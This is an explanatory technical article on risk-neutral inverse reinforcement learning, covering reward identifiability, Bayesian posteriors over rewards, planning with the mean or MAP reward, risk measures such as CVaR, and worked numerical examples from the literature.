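# Risk-neutral inverse reinforcement learning: acting on the mean or most probable reward, and when that is unsafe

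## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations and then acted on

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers, from a demonstrator's behaviour, the reward function that the demonstrator appears to be pursuing. Engineers use it when a task, such as driving, is easier to demonstrate than to specify. The learning system then plans its own behaviour to maximise the inferred reward. However, many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. Risk-neutral IRL plans for a single reward function, either the average of the plausible ones or the most probable one, without considering how badly the resulting behaviour would do if a different one were true.

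Stuart Russell posed the problem as "inverse reinforcement learning" in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which he wrote with Andrew Ng, gave methods for solving it. Control engineers had studied much the same question since the 1960s as "inverse optimal control". In 2007 a Bayesian version followed, which produces a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

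### States, policies and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) models acting step by step. It has states s (where the car is and what surrounds it), actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state. It also has a distribution p₀ over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward r(s, a), one number for each action in each state. In IRL, the learner doesn't know the reward but usually knows the rest.

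A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …. Because the states it visits are random, most calculations use the expected return, which averages over this randomness under one fixed reward function.

Much of the literature also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as "in the right-hand lane" or "touching another car". In matrix form this is r = Φw, where Φ has a row for every state–action pair and a column for every feature, and w lists the weights. Write φ(s, a) for one row of Φ. The weights stay the same from step to step, so they come out of the sum:

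expected return = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)·w] = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)]·w = μ·w

The vector μ holds the policy's feature counts, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. Two policies with the same μ have the same expected return under every w. Once μ is known, scoring the policy against a thousand candidate rewards takes a thousand dot products and no new simulation.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) applied this to a simulated highway, with 15 features describing the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car ahead or behind. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of several styles. For the careful style, their algorithm assigned a weight of about −0.08 to collisions and +0.03 to the right-hand lane. For a style of hitting as many cars as possible, it assigned collisions a weight of +0.23.

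Copying the demonstrator's actions is simpler than inferring a reward, but it leaves the system with no action to copy in states the demonstrator never visited. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, Abbeel and Ng tested a system that repeated the demonstrator's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random everywhere else. It needed far more demonstrations than their IRL method, which came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few. A reward function assigns a score to any state whose features the system can read, so a planner can compute a sensible policy for states outside the demonstrations, or a new policy when the environment changes. However, any mistake in the reward can also affect the policy in those states, where there are no demonstrations to correct it.

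### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrator's behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still treats this degenerate solution as the main obstacle, because a solver that looks only for rewards consistent with the data may return it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves its optimal policies unchanged. More data does not resolve these ambiguities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

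Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing how policies rank. It assigns any number h(s) to each state and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory are summed, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −h(s₀). No policy can influence the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to potential shaping. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator chooses noisily, with better actions more likely, and that the environment's dynamics and discounting are known.

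Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards each kind of data leaves open. For most kinds, the remaining candidates agree on what is optimal in the environment that produced the data, but not elsewhere. For states that an optimal demonstrator could have reached but never visited, the only restriction on the reward is that going there must not be better than what the demonstrator did. If the reward may depend on the next state and the new environment has different dynamics, the learned reward can take essentially any value wherever the dynamics differ.

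Suppose the reward is linear in the features and no state the demonstrator can reach contains ice. The ice column of Φ is then all zeros, so the weight on ice does not affect any return, and −1000 fits the demonstrations as well as +5. The ambiguity is milder for a feature that the demonstrator could have met but avoided, because the behaviour shows that its weight is low but gives little indication of how low.

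Some methods choose a single reward by adding conditions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes penalizing rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, then preferring the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a known bad policy. These conventions are reasonable, but they add no evidence about what the demonstrators wanted, and the penalty assumes that actions the demonstrators did not take were worse.

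### From demonstrations to a posterior

The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to every candidate reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) motivates this with a small MDP in which the demonstrator keeps returning to a state s₁, from which the next state is randomly s₁, s₂ or s₃. A high reward at any one of the three states would explain the behaviour, so choosing one explanation would ignore two others that are still possible.

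The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of each reward function before any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for someone with no opinion, a Gaussian or Laplacian one where most states probably carry rewards near zero, and a Beta distribution for tasks with a few valuable goals among many worthless states. Next comes a likelihood, which links rewards to actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on. The standard assumption, which the field calls Boltzmann rationality, is that the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability

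P(a | s, r) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At β = 0 the choices are random and carry no information, and as β grows mistakes become rare. Multiplying this probability over all demonstrated state–action pairs gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. Multiplying that by the prior, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the reward posterior.

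In an invented example, a delivery robot's demonstrator chooses a paved path over grass three times, with β = 2. Three reward functions are equally probable beforehand. The first gives paving 0, grass −1 and ice 0. The second differs only in giving ice −10. The third gives 0 to everything. Each choice ends the task, so Q* equals the reward. Under each of the first two rewards, the probability of choosing paving is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and the probability of choosing it three times is 0.68. Under the third, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.125. The posterior probabilities are therefore 46%, 46% and 8%. The choices have made the all-zero reward unlikely, whereas a purely optimal demonstrator could never have ruled it out. The first two rewards remain equally probable because none of the choices involved ice.

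The formula also makes it hard to infer the size of a penalty. If grass had a reward of −3, the robot's demonstrator would choose paving with probability 0.9975; if it had a reward of −30, the probability would be almost 1. A hundred such choices favour the larger penalty by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. The inferred penalty for a rare and serious harm therefore depends heavily on the prior.

Boltzmann rationality settles the scale of the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that once β is fixed, doubling the reward changes the predicted pattern of mistakes, so the data can be used to distinguish the two rewards. Without a settled scale, a mean over rewards would favour whichever ones had large numbers. But the inference then depends on a model of people that is certainly wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,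 list ways in which human choices depart from the model, including how people discount the future, and cite experiments in which a wrong model of the demonstrator led to large errors in the inferred reward. A posterior represents uncertainty about the reward given the model, and doubt about the model itself is included only if someone adds it.

### From the posterior to a policy

The posterior rarely has an exact formula. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through the space of rewards and spends more time where the probability is higher. This produces a list of reward functions that each represent an equal share of the probability, but it works poorly beyond small problems. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead fit an approximate posterior with a neural network, which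 they trained on raw pixels from two Atari games. They also note that the IRL systems that had reached real-world scale, including one for routes in Google Maps and others for self-driving cars, generally learn a single reward function (a point estimate) rather than the whole posterior.

A designer infers a posterior over rewards from demonstrations, uses it to set a reward or a criterion, and then chooses a policy. Risk neutrality enters at the second step. The designer can reduce the posterior to its mean, which gives the highest expected return over all the candidate rewards, or to the MAP (maximum a posteriori) reward, the one with the highest posterior density. Alternatively, the designer can keep all the candidate rewards and choose a policy by a criterion that gives extra weight to the bad cases, which makes the planning risk-averse.

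Such criteria need a measure of how bad the bad cases are, and two from finance dominate. Suppose that a policy has the following returns under ten equally probable reward functions:

12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 5, −35

The policy's mean return is 5. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at a chosen low quantile. At the 20% quantile it is 8, the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds under at least eight of the ten rewards. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 20% of cases, here 5 and −35, so it is −15. If the −35 were −350, the VaR would still be 8, but the CVaR would fall to −172.5. A second policy that returns 4 under all ten rewards has a mean, VaR and CVaR of 4. A risk-neutral learner prefers the first policy because its mean is higher.

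For a list of samples, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use an equivalent formula that also works when the cut falls in the middle of a sample:

CVaR = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / q )

Here X is the return and q is the share of worst cases, 0.2 in the example. Setting σ = 8 gives 8 − 4.6/0.2, which is again −15. Papers label this share differently. Brown and colleagues write 0.95 for the worst 5%, whereas Bajgar and colleagues write 0.1 for the worst 10%, so the parameter alone is a poor guide to how cautious a method is.

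Even with the scale settled, returns under different rewards are not fully comparable. Adding a constant to one candidate reward raises every policy's return under it by the same amount without changing behaviour, so the constant cannot be inferred from demonstrations. Such a shift doesn't affect how policies rank by mean return, but it can change how they rank by CVaR, because it can move a candidate into or out of the worst 20%. One remedy, which Brown and colleagues include in their method, is to apply the same formulas to regret, the return lost relative to a baseline policy under the same reward, so that the constant cancels.

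### Two meanings of "risk-neutral"

The ten returns above differ because the true reward is unknown. This is epistemic risk, which more demonstrations or a question to the demonstrator could reduce. Aleatoric risk comes from chance events in the environment, such as a tyre bursting or another driver swerving, and would remain even if the reward were known exactly. Brown and colleagues illustrate epistemic risk with a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road and a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Neither machine knows the reward associated with what it has encountered, but a wrong guess could do much more harm in the car's case.

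"Risk-neutral IRL" can describe either the learner or the demonstrator. Here it means a learner that ignores its own uncertainty about the reward when it plans. Other authors use the phrase for a model that assumes the demonstrator cares only about average outcomes. The Boltzmann likelihood includes that assumption, because Q* is an expected return. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) point out in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a method can therefore fail to distinguish two random rewards with the same mean, even when one has a far worse tail. The two senses are independent. For example, a planner that maximises CVaR over the posterior is averse to epistemic risk, but it may have obtained that posterior by assuming a risk-neutral demonstrator.

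Risk-sensitive IRL drops the assumption that the demonstrator is risk-neutral. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) models a person as judging an uncertain cost by its worst average over a set of probability distributions. The person is risk-neutral if the set contains only the true distribution and plans for the worst case if it contains every distribution, with CVaR in between. The method infers both this set and the cost function from behaviour. Ten people drove in a simulator behind an erratic lead car, trying to stay close without hitting it. In the extended version, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), the method needed a minute of driving from each participant to reproduce styles from highly cautious to risk-neutral. Its predictions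 were more accurate than those of a model that assumed risk neutrality, most clearly where a collision was possible.

This improves the inference but does not tell a learner what to do about the ambiguity that remains. A driver who keeps her distance from an erratic car knows that she dislikes collisions. Her driving shows how she handles uncertain traffic, but it includes no examples of acting while unsure of the goal. When Singh and colleagues infer the cost function by maximum likelihood, they again get a point estimate. A plan based on that estimate relies entirely on it being right, even if the plan copies the driver's caution towards traffic. Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt these methods to uncertainty about the reward. They also choose not to copy the demonstrator's attitude to risk, arguing that a policy robust to the learner's own uncertainty could be safer than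 the demonstrations.

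## Planning for the mean reward

Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007, also gave the standard justification for planning with the mean reward. They separated two tasks. The aim of reward learning is to estimate the reward itself, and the posterior mean is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. The aim of apprenticeship learning is to find a policy that does well under the unknown true reward. They arrived at the mean here too, this time because a policy's value is a linear function of the reward.

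### Why one reward function is enough

Their rewards depend only on the state, so in an MDP with N states a reward function is a list R of N numbers. Fix a policy π and let T be the matrix of its transition probabilities, whose entry T(s, s′) is the chance that following π from s leads next to s′. The policy's value in a state is its expected return from there, which equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of wherever the policy goes next. For all states at once,

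V = R + γTV, and therefore V = (I − γT)⁻¹R

The matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Its row for state s lists how often the policy visits each state when it starts in s, with later visits discounted. So the value of s is a weighted sum of rewards, just as μ·w is a weighted sum of feature weights.

Suppose γ = 0.5 and a policy starts in state 1, moves to state 2 and stays there. It makes one visit to state 1 and a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 visit to state 2, so its value is R₁ + R₂. If the rewards (R₁, R₂) are equally likely to be (4, −1) or (0, 5), the policy's value is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, or 4 on average. Its value under the mean reward, (2, 2), is also 4.

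This always happens, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

E[V] = (I − γT)⁻¹E[R]

The left side is the policy's average value over the posterior, and the right side is its value under the mean reward. Since the two are equal for every policy, ranking policies by either one gives the same order. An MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state, so such a policy for the mean reward also has the highest expected return over the posterior from every starting state.

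A designer with a thousand sampled rewards can therefore average them and solve one ordinary MDP, instead of searching for a policy that does well across all thousand. The equivalence also holds for policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning that it does better than the policy's average. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging the advantage over the sampled rewards gives exactly the advantage under the mean reward. So a system that keeps every sample but trains on the average return is still planning for a single reward function, the mean.

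### How PolicyWalk estimates the mean

Ramachandran and Amir estimated the posterior mean by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of possible reward functions:

1. Start at a random point on the grid and compute the optimal policy for that reward.
2. Pick a neighbouring point at random as a candidate.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the candidate reward. If it isn't, compute the new optimal policy, starting from the old one, which usually takes only a few steps.
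4. Move to the candidate if its posterior density is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities, and otherwise stay.

A candidate half as probable as the current reward is therefore accepted half the time. The algorithm uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1. Over a long run, the average of the visited rewards approaches the mean reward.

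Ramachandran and Amir proved that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of states. They considered this no real restriction, because multiplying the mean by a positive constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy. But the size of the rewards also affects the likelihood, which is used to compute the mean. If β stays fixed and all rewards are tiny, the likelihood is that of a nearly random demonstrator. With 100 states, rewards of at most 0.01, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the modeled demonstrator picks the better of two actions at most about 55% of the time. Raising β would correct this, but the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the product of β and the largest reward. The guarantee therefore covers only cases in which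 the demonstrations carry little information.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated imperfect demonstrators, one that had not finished learning and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Its reward estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. They tested these policies in the same environments that produced the demonstrations, and listed transfer to different dynamics as an open question.

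The cost of sampling rises steeply with the number of states. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the computing time per effective sample, a count that allows for the similarity of successive samples. For PolicyWalk it rose from 0.86 seconds on a grid of 9 states to 246 seconds on a grid of 144. Their own algorithm, ValueWalk, needed 0.20 and 0.77 seconds. It samples the optimal action values Q* and works out the reward from them, which takes one step:

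R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max over b of Q*(s′, b)]

Computing Q* from a reward requires solving the whole planning problem, so computing the reward from Q* instead avoids the step that takes the most computation. PolicyWalk is still in use. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments with PolicyWalk in a structured environment and with ValueWalk in one where every state had its own random reward. Both used a more efficient way of proposing candidates.

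### How far the theorem reaches

Ramachandran and Amir stated their result in terms of loss. A policy's loss in a state is the value of the optimal policy there minus its own value, both under the true reward. They combined the losses in different states into one number with a p-norm, which raises each loss to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the sum of the losses, and as p grows it approaches the largest loss. According to their theorem, the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss for every p.

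The proof supports this only for p = 1. It shows that the policy has the highest expected value in each state separately. The expected sum of losses is the sum of the expected losses, so minimising each expected loss minimises the total. For larger p, the expectation can't be split into a sum over states, because it depends on which losses occur together.

A counterexample has two states and two equally likely rewards, A and B. Each action leads to a different end state.

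| State | Action | Loss under A | Loss under B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | y | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | u | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | v | 1.1 | 0 | 0.55 |

Planning for the mean reward selects x and u. Under either reward, one of these choices loses 1, so the expected largest loss is 1. Taking x and v gives a largest loss of 1.1 under A and 0 under B, which averages 0.55. For p = 2, the expected loss is 1 for x and u and 0.74 for x and v, so x and v again do better. Only the expected sum of the losses favours x and u, at 1 compared with 1.05 for x and v.

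The mistake does no harm when a system starts from one known state, because the proof establishes the highest expected return from that state. It matters to someone who judges a policy by its worst starting point, such as a company that runs the same policy at many sites. Someone worried about the total damage in a bad case would have the opposite preference, because x and v together lose 2.1 if A is true, whereas x and u together never lose more than 1. The mean reward contains no information about which losses occur together, so it can't address either concern.

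The theorem also assumes the transition probabilities T are known. Value is linear in the reward R but not in T, so if both are uncertain, a planner that averages each separately will generally get the wrong value.

Finally, the theorem compares only policies that learn nothing more about the reward while acting. Suppose one of two doors is worth +10 and the other −10, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Both doors then have a mean reward of 0. Asking the demonstrator which door is better, for a penalty of 1, and then choosing that door would earn 9, but a planner that has replaced the posterior with its mean assigns no value to the answer.

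### What the mean leaves out

Many different posteriors have the same mean. A place whose reward is certainly +1 has the same mean as one whose reward is +2 with 99% probability and −98 with 1% probability. The mean also omits how rewards vary together. Suppose a robot has two errands, each equally likely to be worth +3 or −1. Each errand has a mean reward of 1, so the pair has a mean of 2. Running both yields either 6 or −2 if their values always match, but exactly 2 if they always differ.

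Demonstrations routinely produce such correlations. Adding the same amount to the Q* of every action in a state leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and each Q* depends on the Q* values of the states that follow. Bajgar and colleagues therefore built correlations into their 2026 method for approximating the posterior.

In one of the 2024 ValueWalk experiments, a demonstrator starts in a corner of a nine-cell grid and heads for a goal worth +10, which ends the task, while avoiding an unsafe cell worth −30. After 50 demonstrated steps, the posterior still gave some probability to a mildly negative reward for the goal, because a demonstrator might also head there to escape something worse. But the goal's reward was negative only in samples where other cells had negative rewards too. Averaging the samples combines "seek the goal" and "escape the grid" into one reward function, which may not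 explain the behaviour as well as either does. Choi and Kim raised a related objection in 2011, that the policy for the mean reward can contradict the demonstrations.

Javed and colleagues give an example where the spread of possible rewards matters. A cart balances a pole on a track, and its reward is b times its position, measured from the centre with right as positive. The value of b is unknown and uniformly distributed between −1 and 0.2. Its mean is −0.4, so a planner that maximises the mean reward moves the cart left, just as it would if b were known to be exactly −0.4. But if b is 0.2, moving left lowers the reward, while staying at the centre gives a reward of zero whatever b is.

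How much return this loses depends on the problem. In 2026 Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells and sampled each posterior with ValueWalk. They compared planning for the mean reward with maximising the CVaR over the worst 10% of sampled rewards. They scored both on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of the optimal policy under the true reward.

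| Policy | Average return over the posterior | Average in the worst 10% of cases | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the mean reward | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| Maximises CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |

The mean-reward policy had the higher average, as the theorem predicts, and did slightly worse in bad cases. The differences are about as large as the standard errors. These gridworlds are a mild test of risk neutrality because they drew each cell's reward from a Gaussian distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. Ignoring the spread is also defensible in principle if the reward already measures how much each outcome matters, including how much worse a disaster is than a nuisance.

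### The mean depends on the scale of each reward

Averaging reward functions makes sense only if they share a unit, because a function with a larger scale has more influence on the mean. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. The first gives +1 for going left and nothing for going right, while the second gives +3 for going right and nothing for going left. The mean reward is 0.5 for left and 1.5 for right, so the planner goes right. If the first function is multiplied by 10, the best action under each function stays the same, but the mean reward for left rises to 5 and the planner goes left.

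Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β only partly determines these weights. Suppose β = 1 and a demonstrator goes left in seven of ten choices. A reward of +1 for left predicts going left 73% of the time, whereas a reward of +10 predicts it almost always, so the three choices of right favour +1 by odds of more than ten billion to one. If all ten choices had been left, the data would favour +10 over +1 by 23 to 1. But as with the delivery robot's grass penalty, the data could not distinguish +10 from +100, even though those two values affect a mean very differently.

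A fixed β also assumes that the demonstrator is equally reliable everywhere. If the assumed β is too high by the same factor in every state, the inferred reward differences between actions all shrink together, which has little effect on how the actions compare. But a driver may be attentive at junctions and careless on empty roads. The model would then infer from the driver's consistency at junctions that the reward differences between choices there are larger than they are, relative to those on empty roads.

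Another solution is to put every candidate reward on the same scale. In Javed and colleagues' experiments with demonstrations, each candidate's feature weights have a unit norm (their squares add up to 1). This turns the rewards for left and right into +1 each, so the planner is indifferent between them. The rule prevents any candidate from dominating through large numbers alone, but choosing this rule still affects the plan.

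For example, suppose that one of two equally probable candidates treats a crash as 1.33 times as bad as losing a unit of progress, and the other treats it as 100 times as bad. With unit norms, their weights on progress and crashes are about (0.6, −0.8) and (0.01, −1.0). The mean is about (0.305, −0.9), which makes a crash about three times as bad as losing a unit of progress. If the designer instead rescales the same candidates so that each has a weight of 1 on progress, the crash weights are −1.33 and −100, and the mean makes a crash about 51 times as bad. A policy that causes one crash to gain ten units of progress is worthwhile under the first mean but not under the second.

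### Choosing which rewards to average

The prior affects the mean too, especially where the demonstrations provide little evidence. Ramachandran and Amir showed this with simulated adventure games, in which neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. A prior that included this relationship gave more accurate reward estimates than priors that treated each state separately. But a designer often lacks such knowledge and then needs a prior that favours no particular rewards.

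In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) wanted to carry demonstrated behaviour over to an environment with different dynamics, or with a known limit on some cost. The mean-reward argument still holds there. The best return that any permitted policy could achieve under each reward is fixed, so minimising the average shortfall from it is the same as maximising the return under the average reward.

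They then showed that the usual uniform prior, which draws every reward independently from between −1 and +1, favours some behaviours. In their example, the demonstrator can stay in state 1 or move to state 2, where both available actions stay in state 2. With γ close to 1, staying in state 1 is best only if its reward is higher than those of both actions in state 2. Each of the three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so before any demonstration the prior gives staying a 1/3 probability of being best and moving a 2/3 probability, only because state 2 offers more actions.

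Lazzati and Metelli's alternative limits the value of each state and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one, instead of limiting the rewards directly. A uniform prior over the rewards that meet these limits gives every policy the same weight, apart from policies that take some action too rarely. The average of those that also fit the demonstrations, which they call the reward centroid, has an exact formula. Every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with policy π has the form

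r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + (1/β) log( π(a | s) / max over b of π(b | s) )

where V can be any function of the state within the limits. The terms in V are the potential shaping described earlier, with h = −V. For every V the set also contains −V, so these terms cancel in the average and only the logarithm remains. Up to scale, the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state has a reward of 0, and an action chosen a tenth as often has a reward of log 0.1, or about −2.3. For a perfectly optimal demonstrator the centroid is simpler still: in the states the demonstrator visited, it assigns 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to all others.

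The designer can therefore compute the mean reward by counting actions, without sampling or knowing the dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli also bound the number of demonstrations this takes. Suppose an optimal demonstrator visits 50 states, and each demonstration is long enough to have at least a 10% chance of reaching each of them. Then 70 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator requires more demonstrations, because the method must estimate how often each action occurs.

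The centroid rewards actions rather than their results. In simulations on a grid of 100 cells, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the directional actions in the new environment, so that "right" moved the system left. The resulting policies were geared toward repeating the demonstrated actions in the demonstrated cells. This is correct if the demonstrator cared about the action itself, but not if the aim was to reach a particular place. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier evidence that a reward based on the logarithm of action frequencies can fail in new environments, but defend it as the best choice on average when no further assumptions are available. So far, the method works only for problems small enough to list every state, and its equal treatment of policies may also fail once the environment changes.

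The centroid is still a mean, which is clearest in states the demonstrator never visited. For an optimal demonstrator with five possible actions, Lazzati and Metelli's estimator assigns 0.2 to every action in such a state, compared with 1 for a demonstrated action and 0 for any other action in a visited state. The planner therefore treats an unvisited state as mediocre, even though it would be the worst state under some of the rewards being averaged.

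## Planning for the most probable reward

The MAP reward is the reward function with the highest posterior density. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum without moving its maximum, so

R_MAP = the R that maximises log P(D | R) + log P(R)

where D stands for the demonstrations. The first term is larger for rewards that predict the demonstrated actions well, and the second for rewards that seemed plausible beforehand. With a uniform prior the second term is constant, and the MAP reward is the maximum-likelihood reward. Finding it is an optimisation problem, which usually takes much less computing than averaging samples from the posterior. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), gave an efficient method and argued that the MAP reward is also the better one to plan with.

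### Climbing the posterior

Their method is gradient ascent. It starts from some reward function, works out which small change would raise the posterior fastest, makes that change and repeats. With the Boltzmann likelihood, each demonstrated step (s, a) adds

β( ∇Q*(s, a) − Σ_b P(b | s, R) ∇Q*(s, b) )

to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Here ∇Q*(s, a) lists how fast Q*(s, a) rises as the reward of each state–action pair rises. These rates are the discounted visit counts of someone who takes a in s and acts optimally afterwards. The update therefore raises rewards along the route that follows the demonstrated action and lowers them along the routes the model expected instead. A Gaussian prior adds a pull towards its own mean. Where the demonstrations provide no evidence, as with the delivery robot's reward for ice, only this pull remains, and the MAP reward takes the value at the prior's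 peak.

The visit counts depend on the optimal policy, which depends on the reward, so a simple version of the method would solve a whole planning problem at every step. Choi and Kim avoid most of this work with a condition from Ng and Russell. A policy π is optimal for R exactly when no single change of action improves on it, that is, when Q^π(s, a) ≤ V^π(s) for every state and action. For a fixed policy both sides are linear in R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities. The rewards that satisfy them form the policy's reward optimality region. If a task consists of one choice between rewards R₁ and R₂, for instance, the region for choosing the first is R₁ ≥ R₂. Everywhere inside a region the optimal policy and its visit counts stay the same, which allows the following shortcut:

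1. Solve the planning problem for the starting reward, and store the optimal policy with its region.
2. Take a gradient step to a new reward.
3. If the new reward lies in the current region, keep the policy and its visit counts.
4. If it doesn't, look for a stored region that contains it and reuse that policy.
5. If no stored region contains it, solve the planning problem again and store the result.

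Storing policies and gradients this way made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster on a 24-by-24 grid. However, the posterior may have several peaks, and gradient ascent stops at the first one it reaches, which may be only a local maximum.

### Older algorithms as MAP estimates

Several earlier IRL algorithms, which their designers had not presented as Bayesian, also return MAP rewards. Choi and Kim showed this by replacing the Boltzmann likelihood with a general form, P(D | R) ∝ exp(βf(D, R)), where f scores how well a reward fits the demonstrations. Each algorithm then corresponds to a choice of f and prior.

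| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's, from sampled trajectories | Demonstrator's return minus the optimal return | Uniform |
| Maximum-margin planning, without its loss function | The same shortfall, or its square with a minus sign | Gaussian |
| Policy matching | Squared gap between observed and predicted action frequencies, with a minus sign | Uniform |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Log-probability of the demonstrated trajectories | Uniform |

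Maximum-margin planning minimises the shortfall plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖R‖² on large rewards. The logarithm of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² is −‖R‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so maximising the posterior is the same problem with λ = 1/(βσ²). An engineer who adds this penalty to keep rewards small is therefore using a Gaussian prior, perhaps without realising it. Similarly, Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplacian prior when the demonstrator's optimal policy is fully known.

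The equivalence is partly a matter of definition, because exponentiating any score gives a function that can stand in for a likelihood. It also leaves out an important part of maximum-margin planning, the loss function, which requires the demonstrator's policy to beat others by a margin. Without the loss function, the all-zero reward has no shortfall and no penalty, so it is the best solution when the learner knows the demonstrator's exact return. The same problem arises when the demonstrator is strictly optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that, with a Gaussian prior, finding the MAP reward then becomes a convex quadratic programme. Its solution is the point in the reward optimality region nearest to the prior mean. If that mean is zero, the nearest point is the all-zero reward, so a useful answer requires a more informative prior or an added margin.

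Maximum-entropy IRL matters most for current practice. It assigns each trajectory ξ a probability proportional to exp(w·μ(ξ)), where μ(ξ) is the trajectory's feature counts, and picks the weights w that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature counts minus those the model predicts, so the two match at the maximum. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising entropy subject to matching feature counts gives the same solution as maximum likelihood. The method outputs a point estimate, a single weight vector, though descriptions of it can obscure this. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the distribution it derives is over trajectories.

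### The five-state chain

Choi and Kim argue against using the mean with a small example that has five states in a row. The reward is 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in between, and γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always returns to s₁. The optimal policy takes a₁ everywhere, and the demonstrations show this in all five states. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and has to infer the rewards of s₁ and s₅, which lie between 0 and 1. Its priors are Gaussians centred on the true values, 0.1 and 1, with a variance of 1.

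The MAP reward leads to the correct policy, but the posterior mean leads to a₂ in s₁, which contradicts the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, the MAP reward still gives the correct policy, while the mean leads to a₂ in s₂ as well. If a failed move at either end of the row leaves the system where it is, the mistake more than halves the return from s₁, since staying there earns 1 and taking a₁ throughout earns about 2.14.

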